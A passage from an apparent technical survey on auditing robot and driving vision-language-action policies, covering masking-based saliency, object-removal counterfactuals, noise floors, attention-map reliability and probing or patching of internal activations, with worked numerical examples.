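A region's score is therefore the average change in the action when that region is blurred. For example, suppose a picture has four regions: a cup, the gripper, a poster and a bare wall. Here p is one half, and the six masks each blur two regions. Changes in the action are given in arbitrary units.

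| Blurred regions | Squared change in action |
|---|---|
| Cup, poster | 15 |
| Cup, gripper | 12 |
| Cup, wall | 9 |
| Poster, gripper | 9 |
| Poster, wall | 6 |
| Gripper, wall | 3 |

The divisor is 6 × ½ = 3. The cup scores (15 + 12 + 9) / 3 = 12, the poster 10, the gripper 8 and the wall 6. The wall scores 6 even though these figures assume it has no effect, because every mask that blurs the wall also blurs something that matters. The size of a score is therefore uninformative on its own. An auditor should use the ranking, or subtract the average change over all masks (here 9), which leaves the cup at +3 and the wall at −3.

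Masking many regions at once saves time. Blurring one region at a time would require 768 runs per frame for three cameras with 256 regions each, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 100 masks. That still took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy, so the method suits audits of recorded frames but not use on a moving robot. They recommend p = 0.3, but they define p as the probability of keeping a region when describing their algorithm and as the share of regions masked when describing their experiments. Anyone repeating their work would first need to settle whether each mask blurs 70% or 30% of the picture.

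The squared change also rests on an assumption about the policy. If its actions follow a bell curve of fixed width σ around one preferred movement, the standard measure of how far two such distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the preferred movements with the original and the blurred picture. In that case the squared change is a fair substitute. But a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has two preferred movements, and a large δ may only mean that one run went left and the other right. The auditor can reduce this problem by starting every run from the same random noise.

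### How much of the influence falls on the background

To turn the scores into one number, the auditor sorts the regions into three groups: the robot's own arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and nuisance, meaning everything else, such as wall colours, reflections and distractors. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring regions that belong to the nuisance group:

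NMR@k = (nuisance regions among the top k%) / (all regions among the top k%), averaged over frames.

In the example, the poster and the wall are nuisance. The top half of the ranking consists of the cup and the poster, so NMR@50 is ½. The top quarter is the cup alone, so NMR@25 is 0. In a real 16 × 16 image the top 10% comes to about 26 regions, and if nine of them lie on the wall, NMR@10 is 9/26, or 0.35. (The paper's main definition selects regions until they make up k% of the total score, while its appendix takes the highest-scoring pixels. A report should state which rule it used.)

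Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the NMR on a version of π0.5 they fine-tuned on 18 simulated tasks. They ran the policy on those tasks and on 23 new ones, 25 times each under five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 24% of attempts at the new ones. Across all 41 tasks, success was lower where the NMR was higher, with a correlation of −0.77, so the NMR accounts for about three fifths of the variation in success.

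They computed this correlation with cut-offs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and chose 10% because the correlation was strongest there. They describe the effect of the more extreme cut-offs as slightly weaker. An auditor who wants to predict failures should fix the cut-off in advance and check it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Pooling familiar and new tasks may also inflate the correlation, since practice could both raise success and reduce the influence of the background. Every data point comes from the same policy, so the study supports using the ratio to find a policy's weak tasks, but not to rank different policies.

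The auditor decides what counts as nuisance, and that decision can hide a shortcut. If the instruction is "put the cup in the sink", the sink counts as part of the task. A policy that reaches to the left of the sink wherever the cup stands would depend heavily on the sink, yet its NMR could be close to zero. The NMR can also be high for a policy that uses relevant evidence. The researchers list shadows among the nuisance cues, although the cup's shadow helps show where the cup is. Outside a simulator, a segmentation model has to draw the boundaries between groups, and its mistakes distort the ratio.

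Each camera needs its own NMR, because an average over both would obscure how much the action depends on the background in the front camera's image. When the team disturbed one frame of a jar-closing task in four different ways, the NMR was between 0.02 and 0.15 for the wrist camera and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the front camera.

### Removing one object at a time

A grid works poorly in dense traffic, where one region may contain parts of a cyclist, a kerb and a parked van. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited whole objects instead. They applied their method, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA), to Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from NVIDIA.

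From each of 210 drives in the nuScenes dataset, the team took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects. A detector drew a box around each object, and a segmentation model narrowed the box to the object's outline. An image generator then inpainted the object, replacing it with plausible background. Making one edited copy per object gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The team ran the model on both images in each pair and measured how far apart the two planned paths were, called the trajectory displacement.

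Because Alpamayo 1 generates its paths by random sampling, they drew K paths per image and averaged them first. If p̄ₜ is the average position at time step t and T is the last step, the two measures are

AD = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

FD = ‖p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)‖.

These measures correspond to ADE and FDE, but they compare the model with itself rather than with a human driver. A large value means that the object influenced the plan, not that the plan was good or bad.

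Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.663 metres on average, a truck by 0.505, a traffic light by 0.482, a person by 0.458 and a car by 0.348. Individual shifts varied widely. Three quarters of the cars shifted the path by less than 0.4 metres when removed, but one shifted it by 7.8. Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. As one would hope, red lights mattered more than green ones, with an average shift of 0.758 metres against 0.229, although the software could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Some rankings made less sense. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in others a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

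All these figures were measured under unusual conditions. Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still frame and set the input from every other camera to zero, which ensures that the removed object doesn't remain visible in another view. But a model can't tell from one still image whether a pedestrian is walking or standing, and it may depend on the front view in ways it wouldn't with all its cameras. To draw conclusions about a car on the road, an auditor has to remove the object from every camera and every frame that the model receives.

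### Traces that the edit leaves behind

Blurred patches are rare in training images, so a policy may react to the blur itself rather than to the loss of what it covers. Blurring can also remove too little. A large red mug is still a red patch after blurring, so a policy that finds the mug by its colour will act as before, and the mug will get a misleadingly low score. The auditor can check whether the ranking depends on the choice of blur by repeating the test with another fill, such as the average colour of the surroundings.

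Inpainting avoids obvious patches but can leave traces of a removed car, such as its shadow on the road, its reflection in a window or the red glare of its taillights. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared three removal tools before using object removal to test the reasons that driving models state. Five people rated the tools' output on a five-point scale. ObjectClear scored best at erasing such traces, averaging 4.67, while the other two averaged 3.44 and 3.21. It can edit beyond the outline it is given, so it can remove a car's shadow along with the car.

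The team also traced each object from frame to frame and in every camera that showed it, and corrected the outlines by hand. They then discarded a scene if the object was still visible, if some trace revealed it, or if the new background had an obvious flaw. An auditor should write down such rules before looking at the model's response, because otherwise it would be easy to find a flaw in every image that gave an inconvenient result.

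Human ratings of edited images cannot show whether a network responds to traces of editing that people miss. Object size makes this harder to judge. In the tests on Alpamayo 1, the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. Large objects are often close and therefore important, but removing them also means the image generator has to fill in more of the picture. A sham edit, which applies the same tool to an equally large patch of empty road or wall, helps to separate these two explanations. If the path shifts as much as it did when the object was removed, the tool may have caused the shift.

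### Separating an effect from random variation

*What Do They See?* mainly warns that its object rankings change from run to run. When Panda and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. In a scene with about 15 objects, the average number, chance alone would preserve an exact rank across three runs about once in 225 cases and a place in the top three about once in 25. The rankings therefore contain real information, but one run is a poor basis for saying which object made the car brake.

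The team concludes that the model rarely relies on a single object and instead combines evidence from the whole scene. That may be right, but random variation would also make the ranks unstable, particularly among the many objects whose effect is close to zero. The team also found that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. This result is equally ambiguous, because we would expect about the same rate if the edits only shifted the path in random directions.

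A noise floor helps to distinguish these explanations. It is the displacement that appears when the auditor changes nothing. Suppose that, for one image, the sampled paths end with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres along the road, and that the auditor averages K = 8 of them. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of

0.6 × √(2/8) = 0.3 metres.

Displacement is a distance and can't be negative, so random differences don't cancel out when the auditor averages over many objects. An edit with no effect would still show a mean final displacement of about 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 metres. With 32 paths per image, this falls to 0.12 metres. The spread in this example is invented, and each model needs its own measurement, but an effect of a few tenths of a metre means little unless the auditor compares it with the displacement that random differences alone produce.

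To measure the floor, the auditor runs the unedited image many times, splits the runs into batches of the size used in the test, and computes the displacement between batches. A common choice is to count an effect only if it exceeds 95% of these values. For a scene with 15 objects that isn't strict enough. Even if none of them mattered, the chance that at least one would exceed the threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. An object that comes out on top, such as the tennis racket, therefore needs a second test with fresh seeds before anyone calls it a shortcut. (The detector that supplied the label might also have been wrong about what the object was.)

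Seeds can also help reduce the noise. Manalu and colleagues compared each edited run with an original run of the same scene with the same seed, and repeated this for three seeds. When both runs start from the same random numbers, much of the variation is common to both and cancels out in the comparison. The auditor should then average the original paths and the edited paths separately over the seeds and measure the distance between the two averages, because averaging the distances would leave the noise in.

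The same team also measured an upper reference point by blanking all the cameras. This shifted the planned path by an average of 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model, and by 2.58 metres for another driving model, AutoVLA, on the same set of recorded events. A shift of 0.3 metres is about 9% of the Alpamayo 1.5 average. Black images are unnatural inputs, so the figure is a rough scale and not a true maximum. With both reference points, an auditor can report that an object's effect was, say, three times the noise floor and a tenth of the shift with all cameras blanked, which is easier to interpret than a distance in metres.

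### When two objects give the same reason to stop

Object removal can miss a cause completely, however many seeds the auditor uses. Suppose two stopped cars stand side by side ahead, each blocking enough of the road to force a halt. If the auditor removes either one, the policy still stops for the other. Both displacements are zero, so the policy appears to ignore stopped cars. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. This is common in traffic, where a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights can all require the same stop.

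Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, reply by reversing the procedure. They begin with an empty scene, record the planned path, and then add one object at a time. In their example, a car waits to turn left while two vehicles approach. The car would turn at once on an empty road but waits when either vehicle is added, so both count as relevant.

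They tested this in simulation on Autoware, modular open-source driving software, at a T-junction without traffic lights. For a car travelling straight on at 50 km/h, adding a vehicle that would turn across its path shifted the plan by an average of 6.1 metres over five seconds. Adding a vehicle that stopped and gave way did not shift the plan at all. Human annotators of an earlier dataset had labelled a similar vehicle as important, perhaps because a person sees it as a possible danger. The shift in the plan measures only what the planner responds to, so it may miss vehicles that the planner ought to watch, such as the kind the annotators labelled.

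Adding objects was simple in Autoware because the researchers could enter each vehicle's true position and speed directly into the planning software. The test bypasses the cameras and examines only the planner. To get the empty scene for an end-to-end model, the auditor would have to erase every object from the image, which can leave traces, or build the scene in a simulator.

Adding objects one at a time can also miss causes that depend on two objects together. Suppose a parked van narrows a street as another car approaches. The self-driving car could steer around the van or pass the oncoming car if either were there alone, but it has to stop when both are. Adding either object to an empty street would not reveal the reason for the stop, while removing either from the full scene would. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave such mutual influences to future work.

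An auditor can cover both cases by combining the procedures and removing pairs of objects when single removals have no effect. With 15 objects, testing all 105 pairs offline is feasible, but testing all 32,768 subsets usually isn't. Random masking, which blurs many regions together, partly solves this because some masks hide both stopped cars at once, although only a few masks out of hundreds may hide both completely.

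### Deciding which objects should matter

Once the auditor knows which objects influence the plan, someone has to judge whether those objects should influence it. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physics-grounded audit that bases this judgement on the geometry of the scene. It applies to planners that hold an internal vector for each detected road user. The auditor deletes one vector, reruns the planning part of the model and records how much the path changes. This avoids having to paint objects out of the image, but it requires access to the model's internals. The test also starts only after the cameras and detector have produced their output.

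For each object the method computes a plausibility score between 0 and 1:

ρ = detector confidence × max(overlap, urgency) × class weight.

Overlap measures how far the object, or its forecast movement, lies in the car's path. Urgency rises as the time to a collision falls. The audit then combines ρ with the object's influence, which it scales so that the most influential object in the scene has a value of 1:

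suspicion = influence × (1 − ρ).

A roadside object with an influence of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.05 scores 0.86, above the threshold of 0.5, so the audit flags it. A car directly ahead may have an influence of 1, but any object with a ρ of at least 0.6 is exempt. (The full formula adds a term for influence that varies between conditions such as sun and rain, which an audit of single frames cannot supply.)

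Guo and colleagues first tried this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner that they had built to take two shortcuts, braking for mailboxes and, in sunshine, for billboards. The audit found these dependencies with an F1 score of 0.92, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of shortcuts found. Flagging objects by influence alone scored 0.50 because it also flagged vehicles for which the planner rightly braked. The audit's score fell to 0.61 for a planner that relied on the shortcuts only weakly.

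They then audited SparseDrive, a published end-to-end driving model, on 81 real frames with 4,016 detected objects. On average, physically relevant objects changed the plan by 0.046 of the planned path and irrelevant ones by 0.005, a ratio of about 9.5. However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed it by 0.048 on average, about as much as the average relevant object. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the largest of many values against an average, and some outliers are inevitable with about 50 objects per frame. Still, it identifies particular frames and objects to inspect, which the overall ratio cannot do. Deleting the flagged objects raised the average distance from the human driver's path only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, so the effect would hardly have shown in the usual score.

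The study also describes why deleting irrelevant objects and checking whether the plan stays the same can be a misleading test of a repair. If the repair has already deleted every object with a low ρ, the test deletes nothing further, and the repaired planner scores a perfect 1.00 even if the repair misjudged which objects were relevant. Guo and colleagues instead insert a new irrelevant object that was not in the audit. On this test, their repair raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Deleting everything with a low ρ scored 0.99 but removed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

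Physical measures don't cover every case. A child standing still at the kerb has no overlap with the car's path and no time to collision, so ρ is zero, and the audit could flag a planner that sensibly slows down. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for this situation. It calls an object dormant if it doesn't affect the car now but could within half a second through a single move of its own, such as a step into the road. An object is active if removing it over the preceding two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. Any other visible object is a distractor. A language model drafted these labels for scenes from nuScenes, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the drafts.

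The team used the labels to build 7,285 questions about causes in the scene, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also produced 1,000 reference trajectories that show a suitable path after such a change. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model not specifically trained to drive, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 45.8%, and four models scored below that.

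Models that answered more questions correctly were not noticeably better at planning paths in the unchanged scenes. The correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1, though with only 13 models, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but answered only 54.9% of the questions correctly.

*CausalDriveBench* describes each change in the prompt and leaves the image as it was. A model given the prompt "the light is red" while its cameras show green may keep driving because it relies on the cameras, and the benchmark counts the resulting path as an error. Its scores are therefore little help in finding which parts of the image control the action. The benchmark's labels are more useful for this than its questions, because an auditor can remove the labelled objects from the images and see whether the path changes.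 Removing an active object should shift the path, while removing a distractor should cause no shift beyond the noise floor. A small shift after removing a dormant object may be ordinary caution.

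## Attention maps as evidence, and their limits

Removing objects one at a time requires an extra run of the model for each object, and usually an image generator to fill the gaps. An attention map requires no extra runs. If high attention reliably marked the objects that shaped a plan, an auditor could skip most of the removals.

### From attention weights to a map

Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights. A head's weights form a square table with one row per receiving token and one column per supplying token, and each row adds up to 1. PlanT 2.0, a driving model with eight layers of eight heads, produces 64 such tables for every plan. A map has room for only one number per object or image patch, so someone has to choose how to combine the tables. There are three usual ways:

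- last layer, which averages the heads of the final layer and discards the rest;
- sum, which adds the weights over all heads and layers;
- rollout, which multiplies the layers' tables together.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout because tokens lose their separate identities as they pass through the layers. By the second layer, the vector for a car may already contain information about a cyclist. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, so a token keeps part of what it held before. Rollout approximates this by averaging each layer's table Ā (itself an average over the heads) with the identity matrix I, and then multiplying:

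Âₗ = 0.5 × Āₗ + 0.5 × I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

This example uses a model with two layers, one attention head in each, and three tokens: the plan, a car and a cyclist. The weights are invented.

| Receiving token | Raw weights (plan, car, cyclist) | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, plan | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Layer 1, car | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, cyclist | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
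| Layer 2, plan | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The plan's rollout scores are:

car: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24

cyclist: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.34

The remaining 0.42 belongs to the plan token itself. The middle term for the cyclist, 0.3 × 0.4, represents information that reached the plan through the car. The last-layer method leaves this term out and gives the car 0.6 and the cyclist 0.2, while the sum gives the car 0.8 and the cyclist 0.6. Only rollout ranks the cyclist first. An auditor should therefore choose the method before looking at the maps.

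Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention and rollout scores with the effect of blanking out each word in a small language model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In the final layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly vanished in a second model, which judged the sentiment of sentences. There they measured importance with gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

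Rollout also ignores the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, and everything a layer does besides attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the internal vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that in an image classifier, rollout gives the same map whichever answer the auditor asks about. *AtMan* (2023) reports large artefacts at the last two image patches after adapting rollout to models that generate text.

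Engineers accept these gaps because the maps take little compute. All three methods need only one forward pass, so they can run while the machine is moving. *ATA* (2026) describes a robot policy that masks its camera image with its own attention map before it acts. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) uses last-layer attention to infer that some of a driving model's tokens track the car's destination and others track the road ahead. *DTP* (2026) found more attention on irrelevant regions in failed robot runs, which suggests that attention maps could help warn of failure.

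### Attention and object removal in PlanT 2.0

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) compared the attention each object received with the effect of removing that object, in more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. The study used PlanT 2.0, a driving model that plans a speed and path from the road layout, the route, the speed limit and the true position, heading and type of each surrounding object. Because the model has no cameras and receives each object as one token, the researchers could remove an object without leaving traces and read its attention from a single column of the attention map.

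They defined the relevance of an object as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m),

where Δv is the change in planned speed when the object disappears and ADE is the average distance between the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT's output shifts a little when the same objects arrive in a different order, and 99% of those shifts lay below these values. If removing a slow van raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the van is relevant.

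For attention, the method adds up each object's scores over the output tokens that set the speed and path, then ranks the objects from highest to lowest total. It divides each total by the next one down and stops at the first ratio above a threshold β. It flags the higher-scoring object in that pair and every object ranked above it. With totals of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10 and a β of 1.1, the first ratio is 1.07 and the second is 2.8, so the method flags the first two objects.

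Recall is the share of relevant objects that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant. The last-layer method had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Sum had higher recall than rollout, and rollout had higher precision. Sum can flag an object that gets strong attention in only a few heads, whereas rollout favours objects that get it in many layers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez plot these results as curves and give figures by road type only for sum:

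| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

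The recall figures use a β of 1.1 and the precision figures a β of 2.0, the best setting for each, so no single threshold achieves both.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention works in simple straight-road scenes, but only their recall results support this. On single-lane straight roads, about seven in ten flags were wrong even at the strictest setting. Recall was probably high because PlanT 2.0 consistently attends to the vehicle directly ahead, which is normally the only one that can matter there. The model learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed according to that vehicle. A rule that always flags the vehicle ahead might have done as well, but the study has no such baseline.

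Flagging the vehicle ahead fails when other objects matter. In one scene, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes, and the method flagged only the one in the car's own lane. At an intersection, it flagged a vehicle ahead that was already leaving and missed one crossing the car's path. In scenes with two relevant objects, recall was just under half, about what the method would score if it found one of the two each time.

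Precision is harder to interpret. It is higher at intersections partly because more objects matter there, so any flag is more likely to be right. It also depends on the noise floor, under which an object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 m/s (nearly 7 km/h) counts as irrelevant. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, because when two objects would each cause the same behavior, removing only one can leave the plan unchanged.

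Some influences on a model's plan do not come from any single object. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) manually rotated the car while it waited behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic. At a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees, the model abruptly planned to drive on. In its training data, the expert began to turn only when the road was clear, so the car's own angle had become a signal to go. Because turning the car changes the relative heading of every object at once, ranking objects by attention would not reveal this influence.

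### What earlier studies meant by relevance

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention maps explain what a model does. In 2017, Kim and Canny noticed that a driving network's attention maps often highlighted places with no object. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that large attention weights in language models do not necessarily indicate a large influence on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term. Much of the disagreement in driving similarly comes from different definitions of relevance.

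The most favourable result comes from the original *PlanT* paper (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022). In its test, a rule-based expert drove but could react only to the vehicle with the highest summed attention in PlanT. The expert kept 96.8% of its usual driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could react only to the nearest vehicle. This shows that PlanT's attention usually picks out a vehicle the expert needs to avoid, but not that PlanT's own plan depends on that vehicle. The expert also brakes for one vehicle at a time, so the test hardly penalises an attention map that misses a second vehicle. Object removal scored 82.8% in the same test, but Renz and colleagues applied it to a different network, so the gap doesn't show that attention is the better method.

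Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, used human judgement instead. Licensed drivers watched 409 short simulated overhead videos and marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over. PlanT's attention had an average precision of 0.572, a measure that summarises precision over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Ranking objects by distance alone did better, at 0.630, although Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite the study as support for attention.

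Object removal, tested on another driving model, scored only 0.466 by the same measure. If a model attends to a car that might pull out but doesn't yet affect the plan, that attention is correct by the drivers' standard but a false alarm by the removal standard. Human labels or an expert can show an auditor what the driving model should have considered, but not what its plan depended on.

### From object lists to camera images

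In some ways, attention maps are easier to interpret for PlanT 2.0 than for a camera-based model, because each object has its own token and there is no background. In a camera-based model, a cyclist covers several patches, and the visual encoder mixes those patches with their surroundings before the planner attends to them. The tendency to attend to the vehicle ahead may well appear in camera-based models that imitate the same expert, but there is no reason to expect the percentages in the table to carry over.

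Camera-based models also have attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever the question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied them in ten vision-language models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In four of these models, a few image patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention step's output, because their value vectors were small. Removing the sinks changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, but it moved the peak of the attention map onto the object in question in 16% to 72% of images, where it had never been before. Cleaning a map this way isn't always safe, because the Gemma-4 models use their sinks, and removing them changed the output.

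Robot policies have the same problem. *MOSAIC-VLA* (2026) reports that in π0.5, the first language token receives 34.9% of the attention on the path to the action, more than all image tokens together (31.7%). In two sample inputs, over three quarters of the visual attention fell on the wrist camera, much of it where the gripper's fingers appear. An auditor could mistake this for close attention to the grasp. An auditor also can't simply discard every token with suspiciously high attention. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that the content of π0.5's first and last action tokens, which earlier work had called sinks, was not inert.

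Tests that alter the attended regions give mixed results. In driving, the strongest evidence that attention maps show what a planner uses comes from *VLG-Drive* (2026), a camera-based planner. Replacing the 5% of image cells with the most attention by an average cell moved the planned points by 0.717 metres on average, compared with 0.066 metres for the same number of random cells and 0.0009 metres for the least-attended 5%. So attention showed where this planner gets its information, at least in the 12 scenes tested. The test doesn't show that the map identifies individual objects, because it replaced the cells as a group, after two encoders had processed the image.

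*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) found a similar contrast in a model that answers questions about images. Masking the attended regions lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 points for random regions.

For robots, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, found that whether the most-attended image tokens were the best ones to keep depended on the task. They ran the VLA CogACT on 45 of its 256 image tokens. When the robot had to move one object near another, it succeeded 80% of the time with the most-attended tokens and about 74% with lower-ranked ones. In a drawer task, it succeeded 77% of the time with the lower-ranked tokens, more often than with either the most-attended tokens or the full image.

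*Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that follow route instructions such as "turn left at the piano". The team checked whether attention or gradient maps fell on the named landmark more often when the model chose an acceptable action, and only 2 of 60 comparisons supported this. They then painted over the landmark and, separately, an area of the same shape elsewhere. In all 23 combinations of model and edited frames, the model responded when the whole image was blank, but in only six did it respond more to painting over the landmark than to painting over the other area. A map centred on the piano is therefore poor evidence that the robot turned because of the piano. The weak link between maps and actions doesn't prove the maps wrong, however, because some of these steps may not have required the landmark.

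A sharply focused map is also no reason to trust an answer more. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, studied three families of vision-language models and measured a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. Masking the top 30% of patches still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models needed those regions. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models that attend to the right evidence but answer wrongly.

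### When to back a map with an intervention

An auditor may test the objects with high attention scores first, but a low score doesn't show that an object has no effect on the plan. The auditor should measure the attention map's recall, which is the share of plan-changing objects that it flags. This means removing each object in turn in a sample of scenes and checking whether the map had flagged the ones whose removal changed the plan. Recall should be measured on the model under audit, separately for each road type or task. Where it is low, as it was for PlanT 2.0 with two relevant objects, the auditor should test every object.

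An attention map shows only what the model attended to. An auditor needs an intervention to show that a car braked for a cyclist, or that it ignored one. The auditor can remove the object, replace the attended features, as in *VLG-Drive*, or block those features from reaching the action tokens, a method that *VLA-Trace* (2026) combines with attention maps. Each test also needs a control that applies the same intervention to an equally large area that receives little attention.

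The screen saves almost no time for small planners. The original PlanT took about 11 milliseconds per run, so rerunning it with each of 15 objects removed in turn would take about a sixth of a second. *VLG-Drive* takes 1.1 seconds per plan, and each removal also requires editing images from several cameras, so a screen with known recall can save significant work.

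## Reading and altering a policy's internal representations

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its attention. The auditor can find out which facts the activations contain, and can change them to see whether the robot moves differently.

### Probes, and whether the policy uses what they find

To build a probe, the auditor records the activations a at one layer during many rollouts and, with each recording, notes the quantity of interest, such as the cup's distance from the sink. The auditor then fits a linear formula, w·a + b, that predicts this quantity from the activations.

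A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell from OpenVLA's activations whether a rollout had succeeded. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 97.6%. A probe given only the task's identity reached 55.0%, so the first probe's accuracy did not come only from differences in task difficulty. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 49.8%, or chance. A later section covers the use of such probes as live alarms.

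A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that no linear formula can read. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recovered movement-related features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. They also distinguish observability, whether a feature can be read from the activations, from controllability, whether editing the activations can steer the behaviour.

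A policy can represent a distinction between instructions without acting on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several VLAs normal, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions. A probe on each model's late layers identified the kind of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts.

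The control for this is to remove what the probe reads and run the policy again. The auditor subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction:

a′ = a − (w·a / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing the directions a probe reads guarantees that the probe will fail, so the useful evidence is how the robot's behavior changes. When Grant and colleagues removed the directions their probes had used to predict π0.5's movements, rollouts failed, so the network relied on something in those directions. An auditor should also remove a random component of the same size for comparison, since almost any large enough disturbance will make a robot fail.

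Replacing a value is a sharper test than removing it. Grant and colleagues found the 20 of 1,024 dimensions in π0.5's last action-expert layer that best separated four tasks, and a classifier could identify the task from them. They then copied the values of these dimensions from a run of one task into a run of another. If these dimensions determined which task the robot performed, it should have switched to the first task. But in three of five task pairs it still completed its original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time.

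Their most convincing evidence that the policy uses its internal representations comes from the vision-language backbone. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then took the average difference between activations under the real instruction and under the filler, and added this single direction to the activations of the filler words. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 without the edit, 6 with a random direction of equal size and 2 with the direction for another task. With the real instruction, it completed 139. Because the filler contained no goal, this doesn't show that the same direction could override a competing instruction.

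The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone, after pilot attempts at layers 9 and 13 had failed. But a classifier identified the goal best at layer 13, with 76.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% at the first layer. An auditor who edited the layer where the probe was most accurate would have chosen the wrong one. One likely reason is that by layer 13 the image patches already contain information from the instruction, and the action expert has already received input from the earlier layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes finding a representation that suits both probing and steering as an open challenge.

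### Activation patching and its cheaper estimate

Activation patching copies whole activations from a run on a clean input into a run on a corrupted one, so it doesn't require finding a direction first. A layer's effect is the change in the output's score when its clean activation replaces its corrupted one. Testing each layer and token position separately would take 900 runs per camera frame for an action expert with 18 layers and 50 action tokens.

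Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It takes one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which computes the gradient ∇M, the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes:

estimate(ℓ) = (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M.

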